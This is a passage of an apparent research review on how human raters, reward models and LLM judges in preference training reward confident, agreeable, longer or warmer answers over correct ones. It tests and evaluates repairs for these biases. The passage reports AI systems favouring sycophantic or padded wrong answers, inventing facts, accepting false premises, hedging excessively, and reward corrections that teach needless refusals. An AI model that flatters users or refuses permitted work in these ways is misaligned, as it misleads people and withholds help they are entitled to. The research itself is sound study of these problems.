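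Raters also found it hard to judge accuracy separately from other qualities. Hosking and colleagues included texts that the same model had written for a different prompt. These texts were irrelevant but no less accurate, and raters had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked more factual errors in them, perhaps because a bad first impression influenced their other judgments.

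In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to answer cautiously or authoritatively, and in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, this time in 1,500 texts, and Hosking and colleagues checked a sample of 300 themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of the texts:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
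|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many faulty texts as the researchers did when the texts were written without a style instruction, about an eleventh as many when the texts were authoritative, and more than half as many when they were cautious. They marked the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, although by the researchers' count these had nearly twice the error rate of the cautious ones.

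These ratios understate how often individual raters notice errors. Hosking and colleagues took the majority of about four marks per text, so an error that only one rater saw did not count. If raters notice errors independently and raise no false alarms, the ratios imply that one rater notices about 30% of errors in ordinary texts, 19% in authoritative texts and 55% in cautious ones. In the worked example about coughing, the plain, correct answer beat the warm, wrong one only if raters noticed more than half of the errors. By this rough estimate, they would do so only if the wrong answer sounded cautious.

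The check has weaknesses. The researchers knew the purpose of the experiment, and they describe their marks as useful but not strictly unbiased. Each error rate is based on about 60 texts at most, so the difference between cautious and authoritative texts is roughly 6 errors versus 14. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates are not estimates for current chatbots.

Assertiveness also correlated more strongly with overall quality ratings (0.68) than complexity did (0.53). Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of causation is unclear. Confident wording may raise ratings, or a good answer may simply come across as confident. The second explanation is more likely because raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" each text was, and a persuasive answer is often a better one. Refusals may also have strengthened the correlation, since they are unassertive and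 unpopular, and the cautious instruction raised their share from 3.5% to 24%.

However, Command 52B, a commercial model from Cohere, sounded less assertive than Llama 2 13B at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues suspect that RLHF made Llama 2 more assertive, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show it.

Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer texts until the texts became repetitive. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a test in which two people compared 30 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair using markdown, the markup behind headings and bullet points. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, a result that chance could explain. Most of the automatic judges tested on the same pairs chose the markdown version almost every time.

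### Confidence and hedging

Raters may prefer assertive answers because they like confidence or because they dislike doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that raters were biased against hedging but not in favour of explicit confidence. They searched four preference datasets for hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain". Both were slightly more common in losing answers. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of losing answers and 4.47% of winning ones, and expressions of certainty in 2.95% and 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than those expressing certainty. Raters also chose plain answers 9% more often than those expressing certainty.

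Zhou and colleagues then tested a public reward model fitted to these datasets. They used it to score only the opening words of replies to questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?". The openings, such as "I think it's", named no city, so differences in score could reflect only the wording. Plain openings averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges −1.86.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time, but the preference in the datasets was much weaker. The openings are unfinished sentences, unlike the answers the reward model was trained on, so the order of the scores is more informative than their size.

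Another experiment helps explain why plain statements do so well. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capitals, each with the opening words of an AI system's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty. After a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Readers seem to take a plain statement as a confident one.

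This largely agrees with Hosking and colleagues. In their data, cautious texts had the lowest quality ratings, while the authoritative instruction raised ratings only slightly above the baseline. The two studies differ on whether extra confidence slightly raises or slightly lowers ratings, but Hosking and colleagues tested an authoritative tone throughout a text, while the other study tested a phrase announcing certainty.

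Disliking hedges is sometimes reasonable, because a model may hedge when it is more likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine models available in 2023, using 49 prompts, most of which asked the model to express how sure it was. Answers with hedges were right 32% of the time, and answers expressing certainty were right 53% of the time. A rater who knew nothing about the subject would therefore have done better by preferring confident answers, even though almost half of them were wrong.

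Assertive wording is an unreliable sign of accuracy when it has a cause other than the writer's knowledge. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, an instruction made some texts cautious, and those texts contained fewer errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak correlation between how assertive people found a model's explanations of political claims and the certainty measured inside the model. Assertiveness is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, and a reward fitted to the choices of raters who rely on it will penalize a hedge even when the doubt is justified.

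### Agreement with the user

Assertiveness is one of many qualities that could influence a choice. To compare them, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including politeness, friendliness, assertiveness, truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the raters' choices:

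$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out comparisons. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

No single feature dominated raters' choices. With everything else equal, having more of one feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 56% at most. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, though assertiveness sometimes predicted choices better. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

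Small effects add up, however. A feature that gives an answer a 56% chance of winning has a weight of 0.24, so an answer with an advantage on four such features would win about 72% of the time. An answer can therefore be less truthful than the other and still win if it is better in several other ways.

The regression probably understates the weight that raters gave to accuracy, because some of accuracy's effect may appear under related features, such as being informative, logically sound or well supported, and because GPT-4's labels contained some errors. Agreement had an advantage in this comparison, since Sharma and colleagues combined agreement with stated beliefs and agreement with implied ones into a single effect.

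A more basic difficulty is that users are often right, and agreeing with a correct user is accurate. With this in mind, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, re-examined hh-rlhf, the Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In a validation test, the model matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

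The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

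The overall preference for agreement was modest, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Raters favoured agreement more when a factual claim was valid than when it was contested. Part of the effect that Sharma and colleagues found may therefore be a preference for accuracy.

Moral and interpersonal claims are the exception. When such a claim was invalid, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured the more agreeable answer, whereas Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that sycophancy would be worse when raters judge answers to their own prompts, as Chatbot Arena voters do. The pattern fits this conjecture but doesn't test it, because the datasets also differ in raters, questions and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on any of the datasets, so they did not measure how much sycophancy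 these preferences would produce.

Observational data cannot separate a liking for agreement from a failure to notice errors, so Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which raters judged answers about beliefs they had not stated. These raters had no reason to want agreement for its own sake. The researchers wrote or collected 266 misconceptions and, for each, paired an answer that corrected it and explained why with an answer that endorsed it. To make the endorsements persuasive, they generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access.

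The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. "Climate change is a hoax" was among the easiest. This suggests that raters can prefer false answers because they lack knowledge, even if they have no desire for flattery, although some may have shared the misconceptions. It also suggests that adding more raters of the same kind would help with easy errors but do little for hard ones.

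### Ratings that may not express a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings do not express any view of the answer, although the studies above assume that they do. They draw on survey research, which has long found that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

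Researchers searched PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings on a scale up to 100, for cases in which the same person had rated nearly the same answer to nearly the same prompt more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 of the conflicting cases in which the prompt and answer were identical. They judged that 25 (57%) expressed no real preference and 14 (32%) expressed one made up on the spot. In one of those 14, a person scored a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

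The 57% figure covers only cases chosen because their ratings conflicted, so it does not mean that most ratings are meaningless. Some of these raters may also have been careless, though Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks. They accept that many comparisons, especially between clearly better and worse answers, express stable preferences.

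If raters' inconsistency is random, it only weakens the reward for truth and for warmth alike. But in PluriHarms, a second dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent raters rated them about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether inconsistent raters also favour style over accuracy. If they do, adding more of them would not cancel out the bias.

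### Trust in conversational answers

Raters can't penalize an answer for being false if they believe it, and a friendly conversational style makes false answers easier to believe. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask a health question to what they believed was a new AI assistant. The assistant always replied with false information. Participants found it more credible if they saw a highly conversational version than if they saw a less conversational one. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that this held even for blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

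Liao and Sundar suggest that the effect occurs because a conversational style weakens the "negative machine heuristic", their term for the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotion. A chatbot that converses well seems less like a machine, so people stop applying the assumption. Since every answer was false, the experiment cannot show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling truth from falsehood or raises their trust in all answers. Participants also rated how credible an answer was instead of choosing between two.

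Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, also included correct answers. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Half of the participants saw a neutral version. The others saw the same answers rewritten to include "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis and a friendly closing offer. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the tone was warm. This is closer to the choice in the coughing example, because only the tone of the claims changed.

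### Whether checking and expertise help

Both experiments also tested whether people can protect themselves by checking answers. Liao and Sundar gave some participants a warning icon, some an optional button to verify the answer, some a button they had to click before continuing, and others no help. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button. According to McVerry, nearly half of the participants checked when they had the option. Those who chose to check may already have been more sceptical, so the required button is a fairer test of whether checking lowers trust.

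In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants could search the web or consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the answer they were shown. Searching the web did not predict getting the question right, but consulting another AI system did.

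The poor result for web search is partly due to the study's design. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict and took the wrong options from misleading search results. They first planned to reuse questions that earlier chatbots got wrong, but current models answered most of them correctly. As models improve, their remaining errors may be the ones a quick search is least likely to expose.

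Asking raters to look for errors before giving an overall rating may also help. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and rated overall quality, while another gave only ratings. The first group's ratings followed the marked errors more closely, which Hosking and colleagues interpret as priming. But the error marks came from the same people who gave the primed ratings. Someone who believes an answer is false will both mark the error and lower the score, so some of the closer match would appear even if marking errors changed nobody's priorities.

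*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares specialists, who judged long research answers within their own speciality, with near-experts, who judged answers close to theirs. The specialists seemed to have more specific expectations about how thoroughly an answer should support its claims. When they disagreed with a language model grading the same answers, they were less likely than the near-experts to adopt its verdict and more often regarded the difference as subjective. Deeper expertise therefore seems to make raters more demanding about evidence, but not more likely to agree with each other. The study did not measure whether experts would accept a colder tone in exchange for greater accuracy.

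Expertise also changes judgments of tone. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowdworkers' ratings of empathy agreed poorly with those of trained experts and were consistently higher. The crowdworkers may have given speakers credit for kind intentions, whatever their messages said. If the same is true of chatbot answers, untrained raters could overvalue warmth as well as miss errors, and experts might avoid both mistakes.

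Giving raters more time might also help, but outside researchers usually cannot check whether slower raters choose accurate answers more often. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that preference datasets usually omit how long raters spent on their work, their workload and their breaks.

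## Whether reward models and automatic judges prefer style to correctness

Most of the leading reward models of 2024 scored a wrong answer above a correct one at least half the time when the wrong answer was longer or better formatted. Some newer models rarely make this mistake on the same test, but they still penalize correct answers that express doubt and often favour answers that agree with a mistaken user. Several fixes reduce the effect of length and formatting with little loss of accuracy, but the preference for agreement is harder to correct.

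### RM-Bench

Earlier tests of reward models usually took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model could pass these tests by recognizing the strong model's style. To prevent this, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used one model, GPT-4o, to write almost all of the right and wrong answers.

The benchmark has about 1,300 prompts in four areas. For general questions, GPT-4o inserted a factual error into a correct answer, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several answers and used automatic checks to pick out one correct and one incorrect answer. For safety, the right response is to refuse a harmful request or to answer a harmless one that sounds alarming.

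Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

One prompt is "What happened to Schrödinger's cat?" The right answers explain that this thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, with the cat both alive and dead until someone observes it. The wrong answers call it quantum entanglement, which is a link between particles. In the concise style, the right and wrong answers differ by a single word. The nine comparisons are:

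| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the normal cells, the two answers have the same style. In the easy cells, the right answer is also the longer or more formatted one, and in the hard cells the wrong answer is. A reward model succeeds whenever it scores the right answer higher, by any margin, so guessing would give 50% in every cell. A reward model that always chose the plainer answer would get 100% on the hard cells, 0% on the easy cells and about 50% on the normal ones, so a score on the hard cells means little without the other two scores.

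Liu and colleagues report the scores that one reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave three short answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer got 4.48, and the same answer with the incorrect term "entanglement" got 4.47. A wrong answer with an extra, uninformative clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" got 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores imply that raters would split almost evenly between the first two answers and would choose the longer wrong answer over the correct one 54% of the time.

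Of nearly 40 reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy. It was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. Among the top 20 models, 13 scored below 50% on the hard comparisons, and the lowest score was 33.1%. Size helped only modestly. Nemotron-340B-Reward, which has about forty times as many parameters as the Skywork model, scored 56.1% on the hard comparisons but 71.4% on the normal ones.

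Even the leading model missed a quarter of the errors in the normal setting, where style gave no misleading cue. Errors in mathematics and code were the hardest to detect, and the model's hard scores in those areas were only 28.4% and 30.7%.

DPO does not avoid the problem. On four preference datasets, the rewards implied by DPO-trained models' probabilities scored 2 to 5 points higher than separate reward models trained on the same data, but the best DPO-trained model averaged only 62% across all cells.

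Scores have since risen a great deal. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports the following results for reward models with 8 billion parameters or fewer:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, with additional corrected data | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

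All three scores rose together, so the best models did more than penalize length and formatting. The improvement came mainly from better data. The developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, using a smaller set of human judgments to guide language models that labelled the rest. In a test of the human judgments, labels from raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. Labels from raters who also had guidelines, search engines and chatbots raised it to 74.2. Helping raters check answers can therefore improve the reward model, although web searches did not help the chatbot users whom Yazan and colleagues studied. The underlying language model also matters. The two 8-billion-parameter models in the table had the same training data but differ by 16 points on the hard cells.

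### Flattery, jargon and vagueness

RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested a wider set of features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one, exaggerating that feature. For example, a plain sentence about exercise became a numbered list, or gained the opening "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Because rewriting can accidentally change other things, GPT-4o then rewrote that version again without the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority judgment.

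The researchers compared these human choices with those of four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Overall, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time.

LLM judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, whereas people chose it about 50%. The human figure is based on 100 pairs and could be off by about 10 points either way, which is less than the difference. "Sycophancy" here meant exaggerated praise and agreement, often on matters of opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, so the result is better evidence that LLM judges favour flattery than that they favour false claims.

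The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but frequently in different cases. They disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of these pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen at random.

Some of these biases probably began in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the human comparisons used to train the four reward models. Raters had chosen the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. On the rewritten answers, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The reward models may have turned mild tendencies in the data into strong ones. Raters may also have noticed jargon more, and so disliked it more, when it was the main difference between two answers.

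### Which biases remain in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the Llama-based model that scored 86.5% on the hard cells of RM-Bench without the additional data.

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues padded correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, favoured the padded solutions. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and more often scored a shorter, incorrect solution above a padded correct one. Preferring concise answers is reasonable unless it ranks a wrong answer above a correct one. The researchers suggest that efforts to remove the old length bias had gone too far.

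All five models penalized expressions of doubt. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, as one might expect from the bias against hedging in human preference data. A reward model that favored honest uncertainty would score the hedged wrong answers higher.

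To test agreement, the researchers used only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no view. They then added a suggestion from the user:

| Reward model | Favoured the user's wrong suggestion | Favoured the user's correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
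| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

The first column would be zero for a reward model that the suggestion did not influence. The models had just ranked these same questions correctly, so ignorance of the facts cannot explain the failures. The second column should be 100%, and the shortfall suggests that some rankings changed simply because the prompt did. This makes the DeBERTa result in particular harder to interpret. The AllenAI model almost never erred after a correct suggestion, so its 58% is much clearer evidence of a preference for agreement. The reward gaps that Shapira and colleagues measured are evidence of the same problem.

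The audit also found two less obvious biases. Scores depended on where the correct option appeared in a list, and they correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of particular language models' writing.

### Repairs

A repair should raise accuracy on the hard cells of RM-Bench without lowering it on the normal ones, where the styles match. If style had no effect on the scores, accuracy would be roughly equal in all three kinds of cell. The table gives accuracy before and after five interventions, which the text below explains:

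| Intervention | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing format features | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 → 83.9% | 74.9 → 74.1% | 47.3 → 56.5% |
| Subtracting the average effect of format | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 → 20.8% | 74.9 → 54.0% | 47.3 → 81.5% |
| Fixed length penalty | FsfairX | 88.4 → 82.4% | 75.7 → 77.1% | 49.8 → 59.6% |
| Length correction by regression | FsfairX | 88.4 → 59.6% | 75.7 → 74.1% | 49.8 → 80.1% |
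| Reweighting training pairs | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6% | 70.6 → 69.1% | 42.4 → 56.6% |

**Training on counterexamples.** Bharadwaj and colleagues took preference pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as vagueness or flattery, and rewrote the losing answer to display it strongly. They then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the original winner beat the rewritten answer. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, and it rose by about 4 points each for structure and sycophancy. The added pairs always give the feature to the loser, so they train a reward model to penalize it, which can go too far if the model was not overvaluing the feature.

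Counterexamples improve accuracy less on the hard cells. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained five reward models on similar rewritten pairs as a baseline for their own method, and average hard accuracy rose only from 52.5% to 54.5%.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a reward model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown and one without, and found the ten features that responded to Markdown most strongly and consistently. Most of the features that responded to formatting were in the model's early layers, and one became active at the asterisks that mark bold text. The researchers set the ten features to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

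Across six reward models, this raised hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points and lowered normal accuracy by 1.0. A simpler approach subtracted the average difference in internal activity between formatted and plain answers, without first separating that activity into features. It raised hard accuracy to 81.5% in the model shown in the table, but normal accuracy fell close to chance. The subtraction had also removed much of the information about content and left the model with a strong preference for plain answers.

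Sun and colleagues also tried their method on tone, using one reward model. Making the wrong answers slightly more polite lowered the model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing the relevant features raised it to 66.0%.

Fein and colleagues used a related method for other biases. To find the direction $p$ that represents hedging in a reward model's internal activity, they averaged the activity for hedged answers and for direct ones, took the difference and scaled it to length one. They then removed that direction from the activity $h$ for each new answer:

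$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

After this change, the reward models still favoured direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly, but favoured hedged answers on those they had ranked incorrectly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test, stayed at 70.1%. The method also reduced the biases for length and answer position. It failed for sycophancy because making the models agree less with wrong suggestions also made them agree less with correct ones, or had other drawbacks. A single direction may be inadequate because accuracy requires agreeing with users when they are right.

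The simplest way to correct scores after a reward model has assigned them is to subtract points in proportion to the answer's length. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character, or one point per 1,000 characters. The penalty improved both hard and normal accuracy for the reward model FsfairX.

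They also tested an existing method that estimates by regression how reward varies with length and subtracts that estimate. With this correction, FsfairX did much better on hard cells than on easy ones, which suggests that the model's bias had reversed. For a smaller reward model, GRM, the same correction gave 69.5% on easy cells, 70.2% on normal ones and 67.0% on hard ones, close to what one would expect if style had no effect. A correction that works for one reward model can therefore be too strong for another.

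**Reweighting the training data.** Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 preference pairs would change a reward model's errors in the easy, normal and hard cells. They used these estimates to calculate weights that should reduce the model's reliance on style, then retrained the model with those weights. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, so they swapped the winner and loser in those pairs.

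On average, hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and normal accuracy fell by 1.5, but the results varied widely by type of prompt. On general questions, hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, and normal accuracy improved slightly. On code, hard accuracy hardly changed. On harmless prompts that sound alarming, normal accuracy fell from 92.2% to 75.4%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to training pairs in which the losing answer was a short refusal. The longer answer is correct in these pairs, so a general correction against length can teach a reward model to favour unnecessary refusals.

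A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject area, raised hard accuracy by 10.2 points and normal accuracy by 0.6 points but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points. The researchers used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to test the result, so the gains may be smaller on new kinds of prompts.

None of these repairs teaches a reward model much about which answers are true. At best, they stop style from obscuring differences in correctness that the model can already detect. This may explain why normal accuracy stayed between about 69% and 77% in the successful cases, whereas better preference data raised it above 95%.

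### When a preference for style is reasonable

Lists and extra detail can make an answer easier to use, so rewarding them is not always a mistake. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people liked structured answers about as much as the reward models did. Training the reward models on counterexamples then increased their disagreement with human judgments on structure from 12.6% to 17.3%.

Users also prefer different styles, and a reward model that ignored style would be of little use to someone who had asked for a short answer without headings. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow different preferences when choosing among answers with controlled styles. The best of 24 models was right in 70% of pairwise comparisons and chose the best answer from a larger set 49% of the time.

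This objection could apply even to some hard cells in RM-Bench. The detailed wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat correctly describes the box, the radioactive atom and the poison. A reader might learn more from it than from one correct sentence, despite the mistake about entanglement. The objection is weaker for mathematics and code, where a wrong result usually spoils the whole answer. The leading model of 2024 had its lowest hard scores in those areas.

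A preference for style does harm when it outweighs correctness, but developers do not need to eliminate it if it mainly decides between equally accurate answers. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model comes close to this on RM-Bench, scoring 97.6% on the easy cells and 93.5% on the hard ones.

### From benchmark scores to trained models

A reward model's benchmark score is not enough to predict how a language model trained with that reward model will behave. The benchmark contains a fixed set of answers, and preference training can lead the language model to produce answers unlike any of them. Benchmark accuracy also does not measure how far apart the reward model scores two answers, and this gap affects the result of RLHF.

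Liu and colleagues tested whether reward models' scores on RM-Bench correlate with the performance of language models trained with them. They used four language models trained by PPO from the same starting model, each with a reward model fitted to a different dataset. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the trained models' results in mathematics, code and safety. Chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about 7% of the time. They caution that the connection may not hold for other starting models or training methods.

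Shinoda and colleagues found no such connection when they used reward models to label data for DPO. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B had the highest average on two benchmarks, including RM-Bench. They compared it with the much smaller GRM, corrected by the length penalty, by training the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the choices of each. GPT-4 Turbo then judged the trained models' answers against its own:

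| Reward model that labelled the data | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 49.6% | 40.6% |
| GRM with length penalty | 40.2% | 44.5% |

Which reward model did better depends on whether the comparison adjusts for length. Neither win rate measures factual accuracy, and the LLM judge may have style biases of its own.

There is some evidence that repairing a reward model also benefits language models trained on it. Liu, Miao and colleagues changed only the final weights that turn a reward model's internal activity into a score, reducing its dependence on features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. This raised average hard accuracy in five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8%. They then trained each of two small language models separately on the original and repaired versions of one reward model, and used Claude Sonnet 5 to rate the answers. For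 Llama-3.2-3B, the sycophancy score was 0.06 before training, 0.11 after training on the original version and 0.03 after training on the repaired one, while rated quality was almost identical for the two versions. For Qwen3-4B, the repaired version led to lower sycophancy and higher rated quality than the original. Like win rates, these quality ratings do not show whether the answers became more accurate.

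## Experiments comparing models before and after general preference training

Training on ordinary preferences, with no separate signal for truth, has made models more accurate in some experiments and less accurate in others. The results differ partly because the experiments use different baselines. Developers usually apply SFT before preference training, and SFT can itself raise or lower accuracy, so comparing the final model with the base model may give a different result from comparing it with the SFT model.

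### InstructGPT

In an early experiment, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. The gain was only slightly smaller on the questions that the benchmark's creators had not selected for fooling GPT-3. The exception was the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

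Labelers also looked for invented facts in tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain nothing that is missing from the text supplied. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company's announcement of InstructGPT, gives the results at each stage:

| | GPT-3 | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
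| Rate of invented facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |

Preference training doubled the TruthfulQA score, which SFT had hardly changed. But it also doubled the rate of invented facts, which SFT had cut by four-fifths. Comparing only the first and last columns would wrongly credit preference training with a reduction in invented facts that came entirely from SFT. The research paper puts the final rate at 21%, still far above the SFT model's. The SFT model may have had an advantage because it gave very short answers, which would leave less room for invention. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this from its results in a different test.

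InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first, but they also considered truthfulness and had instructions to reward "epistemic humility". This may be why InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at saying "I have no comment" when prompted to do so unless it was certain. Zhou and colleagues found that crowdworkers without such instructions usually mark down hedged answers, so a developer's guidelines can change whether a preference dataset rewards expressions of doubt.

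InstructGPT also hedged too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that the outcome depended on too many unpredictable factors to say, and listed them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labelers, in rewarding humility, had rewarded hedging too readily. The model also tended to accept false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of questions with false premises in the training data.

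### A fall in accuracy on TruthfulQA

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested small open models at each stage of training, using Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The training data were about 100,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, the dataset in which Sharma and colleagues found a preference for agreement. They first ran SFT on the winning answers, then trained the resulting model with PPO and, separately, with DPO.

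They measured five kinds of behaviour and averaged the changes over the four models and both methods:

| Test | Change from the base model | Stage responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question from four or five options | 25% fewer correct answers | Mostly SFT |
| Saying whether a stereotype is true | 150% more agreement | Mostly SFT |
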